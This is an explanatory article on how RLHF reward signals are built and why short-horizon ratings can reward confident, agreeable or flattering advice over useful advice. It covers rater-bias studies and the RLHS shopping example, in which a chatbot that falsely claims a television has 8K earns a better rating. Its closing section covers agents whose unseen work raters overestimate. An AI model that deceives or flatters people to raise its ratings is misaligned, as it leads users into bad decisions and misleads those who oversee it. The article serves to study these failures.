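# Short-horizon reward signals in RLHF and the quality of AI advice

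## How a judgment of one answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model only continues the text it is given. RLHF is one of the steps that turn it into an assistant, and it became widely known when ChatGPT was released in 2022. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires a designer to specify in advance what counts as success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that in RLHF, people define the objective during training by reacting to what the model does. This suits tasks such as explaining, consoling and advising, for which nobody can write a formula for success.

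A rater, who may be a paid annotator, a user or an AI model used in place of a person, usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. That judgment is an immediate rating. The quality of advice becomes clear later, in its outcome, which is what happens to the user after the conversation as a result of following it. The horizon of a reward is how far past the answer the evidence for that reward extends. In the usual form of RLHF, it hardly extends past the answer at all, partly because of the mathematics and partly because of how companies collect ratings.

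### From two answers to a reward

Suppose a user has been offered a job at a small company with better pay and less security, and asks whether to leave their current job. The developer has the model write two answers. Answer A warmly and confidently urges the user to take the new job. Answer B asks about savings and dependants and explains what would make the move a mistake. A rater reads both and picks one.

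OpenAI set the pattern for this kind of data collection with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3, and then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. Two contractors agreed on which of two answers was better about 73% of the time.

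People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so the developer fits a second model to the comparisons. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

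Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer to that prompt, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. With a gap of 0, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a high reward means that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, not necessarily that it is good. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a comparison can go into the training data even if every answer in it is wrong.

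To fit the reward model, the developer penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. If the model scored answer A one point above answer B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average penalty over all the comparisons.

The language model itself then goes back into training. Researchers call it the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing answers. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Chasing the score alone would be risky, since the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what the raters saw, and a policy that drifts far enough can land on odd text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore charges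 the policy for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the answers $y$ that the policy writes to them. The reward model is $r_\phi$, whose parameters $\phi$ stay fixed at this stage. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

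The effect of the KL penalty's weight, $\beta$, can be calculated because the objective has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from this solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained policy, choosing between those two, gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. At $\beta = 0.25$ it gives that answer 98% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. With a small $\beta$, training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time, even if that preference is a consistent mistake.

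Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the separate reward model. Rearranging it expresses the reward of an answer in terms of the policy's probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels. The developer can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is simpler to run and takes less compute, and many openly published models have used it, but it still relies on the same evidence of a person reading two answers and choosing one.

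### An episode of one step

Researchers developed reinforcement learning around problems in which each action affects what happens later. In CartPole, a standard exercise, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns a point for every moment the pole stays up. Each push changes the position from which the next one starts. If a push does no immediate harm but topples the pole a second later, the program earns fewer points, and the algorithm can trace the loss back to that push.

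RLHF, in its usual form, removes this structure. The situation is a prompt from a dataset, the action is the whole answer, and a single score covers all of it. The answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Lambert gives the typical number of steps as one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way. The model responded to a random customer prompt, the reward model scored the response, and the episode ended. Theorists call this a contextual bandit problem, after the casino's one-armed bandit, where one pull brings one payout. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) still formally models the standard pipeline as a bandit with a Kullback-Leibler penalty.

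This setup leaves out the rest of the conversation. The user with the job offer might reply that a baby is due in March, which would make answer A look careless. Later turns are at least text, so developers can include them if they are willing to pay for it. Annotators sometimes rate every turn of a conversation, although Lambert notes that they normally rate only the last. Developers can also treat a whole dialogue as one problem with many steps. They already train agents that use software tools over long sequences of actions, with one reward at the end.

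It also leaves out the user's life after the conversation, even if the transcript covers more turns. No transcript shows whether the small company survived its second year, or whether the user came to dread Mondays there, unless the user comes back and says so. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for assistants that serve long-term well-being. They count as long-horizon outcomes effects that show up over days, weeks or longer, such as reduced regret or progress towards a goal. They note that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation changed what a user went on to do.

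A conscientious rater can try to predict such outcomes, but OpenAI found early on that this is difficult. It asked its contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". OpenAI replaced it with narrower questions that a rater can mostly answer from the text, such as whether an answer contains violent content. A rater who does try to make a prediction about the job will also rely heavily on what the answer has just led them to believe about it.

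### Annotators, users and AI judges

Three kinds of rater supply these judgments, and they differ in what they know at the moment of judging.

A paid annotator sees the prompt and two or more answers side by side, along with the developer's instructions, and often has time to look things up. The annotator is usually not the person who asked, and OpenAI acknowledged that its contractors could misjudge what a user meant because they saw only the prompt. This is a small handicap when judging a summary or a poem, but for the job question, the annotator has to judge the advice without knowing the user's savings, health or temperament.

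Users usually see a single answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside it. If they rate it, they do so with the answer still on the screen. This rating doesn't compare two answers, as a Bradley-Terry model requires, so developers need other ways of using it, and some algorithms can learn directly from ratings of single answers. Companies also show some users two answers and ask which they prefer. In both cases, the user is the only rater who will eventually learn how the advice turned out, but rates it before finding out.

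An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers according to written guidance. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the judge receives a prompt, two answers and a principle from a list called a constitution, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. A newer variant gives the judge a rubric, which is a checklist for the particular prompt. Lambert puts the cost of an AI judgment below one cent, against a dollar or more for a human one, which explains much of its appeal. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This understates the bias in human data, since the same book lists flattery, length and formatting among the things that sway human raters. An AI judge can apply a principle about the user's long-term interests, but it does so by reading the text, often before any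 user has seen the answer.

### Where human ratings stand in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert divides the training that follows a model's first stage into imitation of good answers, preference training (RLHF and its relatives), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The last drives most of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. Published recipes combine all three. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on roughly a million preference pairs and then on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The final training stage of DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, R1, combined automatic checks with reward models trained on preferences.

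Developers now also often train on synthetic data generated from written specifications or constitutions, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The paper adds that human feedback "continues to play a central role" and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it starts from a written document, the Model Spec, and uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply it. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI made these ratings an additional reward signal in training. In a later account quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said this weakened a "primary reward signal" that had been keeping flattery in check.

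The leading companies do not publish how much of their preference data comes from humans and how much from AI. Lambert treats the balance in the latest models as unknown, but reports that many in the industry regard good human data as a serious competitive advantage. The published recipes show that developers increasingly use programs to check answers in subjects where that is possible, and otherwise rely on a judgment of the text by a person or by a model with a rubric.

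When a user asks a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short program can find the final figure in the answer, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. The reward does not depend on how confident the working sounds. Many developers trust such checks enough to drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Anderson and colleagues grant that preference ratings also work well when success is immediately obvious, as with a clear explanation or working code. The question about the job has no known correct answer to compare with. The new company's accounts and the user's experience of the work would settle it, but those facts will not be available for a year or more, and the rater has to choose between answer A and answer B today.

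## What raters reward when they cannot check an answer

A rater could look up little in either answer to the job offer question. The rater can see how confident each answer sounds, how smoothly it reads, how long and tidy it is, and whether it agrees with the user. These features make up an answer's surface plausibility, or how good it seems to someone who has not checked it. People judge each other by the same cues with some success, because those who know a subject tend to write about it clearly and confidently. But a language model can write that way about anything, so the cues are weaker evidence that its answers are good.

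### Why raters go by appearance

Annotators often make up their minds before they finish reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that people had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. They showed 300 people 1,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowd-workers' choices, with three people reading each pair. The answers averaged about 140 words. Readers skipped roughly 16 words of the answer they chose and 22 of the one they rejected, mostly towards the end, and went back to the user's prompt in only about a quarter of cases. Reading with a mouse is slower and less natural than ordinary reading, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, if answer B leaves its warning about savings until the last paragraph, some raters will have decided against that answer before they reach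 the warning.

Raters are also limited by their expertise. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd-workers to mark ten kinds of error in texts written by language models. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether a text refused the request, which anyone can see, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes knowledge or research to judge. The researchers also included texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither fault depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge specific errors.

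Some projects do not require raters to check answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) includes the instructions for Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Annotators were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". This is a sensible way to learn which style or values people like, but it gives annotators no reason to find out whether a piece of financial advice is sound.

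Users who rate answers to their own questions have the advantage of knowing their own circumstances, but they usually asked because they lacked other knowledge that they also need to judge the reply. The user with the job offer, for example, knows how much savings they have but has never seen the new company's accounts. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants about why they give poor feedback, and identified difficulty in verifying answers as one of four main barriers.

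### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues also ran an experiment on tone. They had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to some of the prompts. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another was to sound cautious and uncertain, and two more varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowd-workers scored 1,500 of these texts for quality from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

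Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, which alone proves little because good answers may warrant a confident tone. The error counts are stronger evidence that assertiveness misleads raters. Crowd-workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. In an earlier round with 900 texts, a factual error that raters noticed lowered the overall score far less than a refusal to answer did.

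The researchers knew what they were testing when they made their own annotations, and they concede that the annotations were not strictly unbiased. The models also dated from 2023. Newer work finds the same preference in several datasets, though not in all. For *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers in seven preference datasets. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the remaining questions are closer to requests for advice.

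In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to win, while answers that gave direct advice without first asking a clarifying question were 7 points more likely to win. This preference would count against Answer B, which begins by asking about savings and dependants. In a dataset built from Reddit votes, definitive, unqualified answers were 8 points more likely to win. But in PRISM, where annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions were 8 points less likely to win. PRISM raters wanted balance, and they also marked down answers that declined to express any view.

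Some of the penalty on uncertainty in HH-RLHF is surely deserved, since an evasive answer doesn't help the user. But a reward model may learn a cruder rule than raters had in mind. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, including the kind a good adviser would admit to.

### Length and format

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, though chosen and rejected answers overlap so much in length that length alone is a poor guide to which one a person picked. Formatting has a larger effect. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where users put a question to two AI models and vote for the better reply. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning there by 19 points at equal length. In Community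 Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance of winning by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. The French government runs a similar voting site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), which lists other possible influences on votes, including an answer's opening words and how quickly the text appears.

Voting patterns alone cannot separate the effect of a list's format from that of its content, because answers with lists may also have better content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as possible. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers and compared the majority's choice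 with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists about as much, and the reward models largely agreed with them there. On jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models contradicted the human majority in more than half of cases. When rewriting exaggerated one of the five features, such as padding or vagueness, people tended to dislike the result slightly and a strong reward model tended to favour it, with average correlations of −0.12 and +0.36 respectively.

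Reward models may have learned to favor features such as lists and jargon from small imbalances in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from that data and found that when only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. An imbalance of about four points may only reflect which answers happened to contain technical terms, but a reward model can still learn to favor jargon from it. Vagueness is a particular problem in advice. The claim that exercise "supports health" is harder to fault than an explanation of how it lowers the risk of diabetes, but it is less useful to the person who asked.

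### Agreement

Researchers have studied agreement with the user more than any other bias. They usually call it sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the evidence warrants. The best-known analysis of how human ratings contribute to it is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, empathetic or assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict the annotators' choices from GPT-4's labels.

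The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs it had not seen, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest when the researchers varied the analysis. Annotators also favored truthful answers.

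In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters prefer a true answer to one that agrees with the user. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they prepared a blunt correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Crowd-workers without internet access or other fact-checking tools then chose between the agreeing answer and the explained correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

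The reward model used in training Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, scored the agreeing answer above the blunt correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so siding with the correction should have been easier for them than for a user who did.

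Later evidence narrows the finding. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. For HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, they used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and then score how far each answer agreed with it. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

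| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. That seems right for most subjects, but the last row covers claims people often make when they want personal advice, such as that they were justified in cutting off a relative. For these claims, Chatbot Arena voters, who had written the prompts themselves, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points even though the grader judged the claims invalid. The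 HH-RLHF crowd-workers, who were asking as if they were users, barely favoured it, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

These slices are much smaller than the full datasets, and an AI grader assigned the labels, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The contrast still suggests that agreement pleases people more when they have a stake in the answer. This matters when a company trains on its users' ratings, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it later rolled back. Using AI judges instead does not solve the problem. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the version with exaggerated agreement about half the time, while the AI judges, leading models of early 2025, chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

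### Advice from AI and advice from Reddit

This matters for studies that grade advice by having people read it. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct comparisons of human and AI advice. The study used 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, the researchers collected the top-voted reply, another highly rated reply, and new answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

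The judges were 161 people whose work involves giving advice, including teachers, human resources staff, therapists and personal trainers. The study calls them experts but acknowledges that the word may not strictly apply. Each judge read two posts without knowing where the replies came from, and rated every reply on six statements, such as whether it was likely to be effective and whether it fitted the person's situation. They then ranked the four replies twice, first for overall effectiveness and then for benefit to the person over the next few months.

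GPT-4o and GPT-5 both beat the top-voted Reddit reply on the ratings and in both rankings, and their lead grew when judges thought about long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every statement. The judges could often tell which replies came from an AI and still preferred them.

This is good evidence that people with relevant experience find AI advice impressive when they read it, but weaker evidence that the advice works. In the long-term ranking, judges imagined someone following each reply for months, but nobody followed up with the people who had written the posts. Kumar and colleagues state that they measured perceived quality, not changes in behaviour or well-being.

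Length may also have influenced the judges. On the 25 posts for which the study gives word counts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit replies 113. In a follow-up with 49 judges, a language model revised the Reddit replies in two ways. When it found and filled gaps on its own, the replies grew to an average of 317 words and ranked first for overall effectiveness. When it followed the earlier judges' suggestions and kept close to the original length, they averaged 120 words and came last in both rankings. The longer replies may well have contained better advice, since filling gaps is a real improvement, but ratings of the text cannot separate the effect of added substance from the effect of seeming thorough.

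### How selection can raise ratings and lower value

Most of these biases are modest, and it is fair to ask whether a few percentage points matter. They matter more once training starts to pick out the answers that raters like best, and a small calculation shows why. Let $V$ be an answer's true utility, meaning how good the outcome of following it is by the user's own preferences, and let $S$ be its surface plausibility. Measure both in standard deviations from the average answer, assume that they follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve), and suppose that the rating is

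$$R = 0.3V + S$$

This rater responds a little to true utility and a lot to plausibility. The weight of 0.3 is an illustration, not an estimate from data.

If $V$ and $S$ are independent, the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.04$. An answer rated two standard deviations above average then has an expected true utility of $2 \times 0.3 / 1.04 \approx 0.57$ and an expected plausibility of $2 \times 1 / 1.04 \approx 1.92$. An answer two standard deviations above average in true utility would have a $V$ of 2. The highly rated answer is better than average, but its rating comes mainly from sounding good.

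Now suppose that useful answers tend to sound worse, perhaps because they admit doubt or raise risks the user would rather not think about. If the correlation between $V$ and $S$ is −0.4, the standard deviation of $R$ falls to about 0.92, and the covariance between $V$ and $R$ is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$. Expected true utility is $2 \times (-0.1) / 0.92 \approx -0.22$. The highly rated answer is now worse than average, even though the rater gives true utility a positive weight. For a rater who gives it a weight of $w$, and a correlation of $\rho$, the general formula is

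$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid R \text{ is two standard deviations above average}] = \frac{2\,(w + \rho)}{\sqrt{w^2 + 1 + 2w\rho}}$$

Selecting for higher ratings lowers true utility when $w + \rho$ is negative. With a weight $w$ of 0.3, this happens whenever the correlation $\rho$ is below −0.3.

| Correlation between true utility and plausibility | Expected true utility, weight 0.3 | Expected true utility, weight 1 |
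|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.22 | 1.10 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 1.41 |
| +0.4 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

Selecting more strongly for high ratings makes the expected gain or loss in true utility larger. With a weight of 0.3 and a correlation of −0.4, an answer rated three standard deviations above average has an expected true utility of −0.33. In RLHF, a smaller penalty for drifting from the reference model has this effect, even without the errors that a reward model makes when a policy optimises against it too hard.

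### When plausibility is good evidence

The table also shows how much depends on whether plausible answers tend to be better, and they often are. In the careful annotations by Hosking and colleagues, texts written in complex language had fewer factual errors, so a reader who took sophistication as a sign of accuracy would have been right in that case. Across the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, raters consistently preferred direct, relevant answers. In Community Alignment, they also preferred concrete steps to abstract advice about mindset, by 17 points. A user who meant to act on the advice would probably want the same. If the correlation is +0.4, even the inattentive rater in the example selects answers with an expected true utility of 1.21.

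The correlation between an answer's ratings and its true utility can differ by subject, and even by feature of the answer. In the 2023 experiment, caution made texts look worse to crowd-workers, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts. The correlation is especially hard to estimate for advice, because that requires a measure of true utility that does not come from reading the answer.

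The other remedy is to get raters to give more weight to true utility. In the example, a rater who weighs it equally with plausibility picks answers of above-average value even when the correlation is −0.4. Giving raters sources and time should help, and some evidence, most of it indirect, suggests that it does. Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowd-workers had missed, but they differed from the crowd-workers in expertise and motivation as well as care. In the mouse-tracking study, people who re-read an answer agreed with each other more often. People who read more slowly agreed less, probably because they slowed down on harder pairs, so extra time alone may not help much.

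*Feedback by Design* tests more directly whether helping raters improves their feedback, though with only twenty people. Each completed one task with ChatGPT and another with an interface that had six added aids for giving feedback, and they gave better and more frequent feedback with the aids. For the question about the job, a rater with good sources could check what similar jobs pay and how often small companies fail, and might then see more merit in answer B's warnings. The rater would still have to guess how the job would turn out for this particular user.

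## How an answer changes the forecast it is judged by

A rater needs to know something about the company to predict how the new job would turn out, and much of that knowledge may come from the answers themselves. If answer A describes the company as growing fast and short of experienced staff, a careful rater will reasonably expect the move to go well. Preferences for length, confidence and agreement can distract raters from the outcome, but even an unbiased rater who cares only about what happens to the user has to forecast the outcome from beliefs that the answer helped to create.

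A model in training can therefore earn a better rating either by giving advice that leads to a better outcome or by making the rater expect one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings favour answers that raise expectations unrealistically. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also lead the user into a bad decision. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.

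### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues separate the conversation from what the user does afterwards. When the conversation ends, the user is in some state of mind, $z$, which includes their beliefs and perhaps their mood. The user then acts, and each later step brings a reward, positive or negative, according to the user's own preferences. The utility of what happens over the following steps, up to step $N$, is

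$$U = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^N r_N$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to future rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps later counts for 81%.

Nobody knows these rewards when the conversation ends, so the rater has to estimate them. Let $s$ stand for the relevant facts, such as whether the new company is solvent. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the expected utility if the facts are $s$ and the user acts as someone in state of mind $z$ would. The two values are then

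$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, EU(s,z) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s p(s)\, EU(s,z)$$

Here $b(s \mid z)$ is the probability the rater assigns to the facts after reading the answer, while $p(s)$ comes from a source that the answer cannot influence. If someone has observed the facts, $p(s)$ is 1 for the true ones. Otherwise, Liang and colleagues take $p(s)$ from a world model, which predicts what would happen. This can be another language model, as long as its prompt leaves out the conversation.

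The state of mind $z$ appears in both formulas because advice changes what the user does, as it should. In the foresight formula, $z$ also changes the probabilities assigned to the facts. Telling the user that the company is solvent raises the foresight value of taking the job, even though it has no effect on whether the company is solvent.

### The shopping example

The main test case in *RLHS* is an online shop with a chatbot. Customers can see which products are for sale but have to ask about their features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best deal scores 1. A customer who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,000 scores 0.67.

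Suppose that a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot explains this, and the customer buys nothing. Another chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K and is the best deal. If the customer believes this with probability 0.9 (a figure chosen for illustration), the foresight value of buying it is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

The customer buys the television, which turns out not to have 8K.

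| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| This one has 8K | Buys it | 0.8 | −1 |

With these values as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater would prefer the false answer 69% of the time before delivery and 27% of the time afterwards. Training can magnify the difference. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that began by giving both answers equally often would end up giving the false one more than 99.9% of the time if trained on foresight, and almost never if trained on hindsight.

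The example doesn't require an especially gullible customer. If the customer believes the claim with probability $q$, buying has a foresight value of $2q - 1$, which is positive when $q$ is above 0.5. A sensible customer buys exactly when this value is positive, so any lie persuasive enough to cause the bad purchase also earns a better rating than the truth.

Leaving something out can have the same effect. Suppose the word "premium" in the product's name has led the customer to believe there is a 0.6 probability that it has 8K. A chatbot that never mentions resolution leaves the foresight value of buying at 0.2, while one that corrects the mistake lowers the customer's probability to 0.

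If the shop did have a suitable television at the best price, an honest recommendation that the customer fully believed would score 1 on both measures. The incentive to mislead arises when the truth is disappointing, as it often is when people need advice. Liang and colleagues observed this when they trained models on immediate ratings: satisfaction was high, but purchases were poor.

### How much of the future a rater has to see

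Showing raters what happened next removes some of the guesswork. Liang and colleagues calculate how much can still go wrong if the rater sees the consequences only up to step $N$. If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the difference in utility between two policies over those steps can differ from the difference over the whole future by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

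This is the largest difference the unseen steps could make. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because discounting makes distant rewards count for less. The table assumes a reward range of 1. Its third column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give the highest probability that a rater who could see the whole future would prefer one of two answers that look equally good up to step $N$.

| Last step seen, $N$ | Bound, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Highest preference, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Bound, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
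|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99.99% | 99 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 75% | 81 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 51% | 60 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible difference over the whole future is 10 points, so a rater who sees only the first step may be missing nine-tenths of what matters. A rater who sees the first 50 steps misses almost nothing. But if the user is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, a rater who sees 50 steps can still miss up to 60 of a possible 100 points. Someone deciding on a career may well be that patient, even if each step is a month.

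Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where $N = 0$. This accounts for the missing evidence, but a real rater makes a forecast in its place, and the bound doesn't measure how far an answer can distort that forecast.

The bound also holds only if the visible steps are correct. If a simulator scores one answer 0.1 too high at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, the error adds up to about 1 by step 50. That is over twenty times the 0.046 error from ignoring later steps. Real outcomes avoid the simulator's error, but they also depend on luck and other causes besides the advice.

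Liang and colleagues reply that a simulator's mistakes do not depend on the model's answer, so the model has no incentive to manipulate them. This holds for persuasion, because a false claim in the conversation cannot affect a simulator that never receives the conversation. But the model's answer still affects which action the user takes, and a simulator can be too optimistic about some actions. If it nearly always predicts that small companies will survive, a policy can earn more reward by urging people to join them. Training with a weaker simulator still produced positive true utility in the shop, where the simulator mainly has to establish whether a product meets the customer's needs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

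### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong about events that have already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies AI agents that do some of their work unseen, such as an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. The rater sees the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the policy to maximise how good its work looks on average, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of how good it is, $J$.

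The gap between the two depends on the rater's errors. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work, counting zero whenever there is no overestimate, and let $E^-$ be the same for underestimates. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

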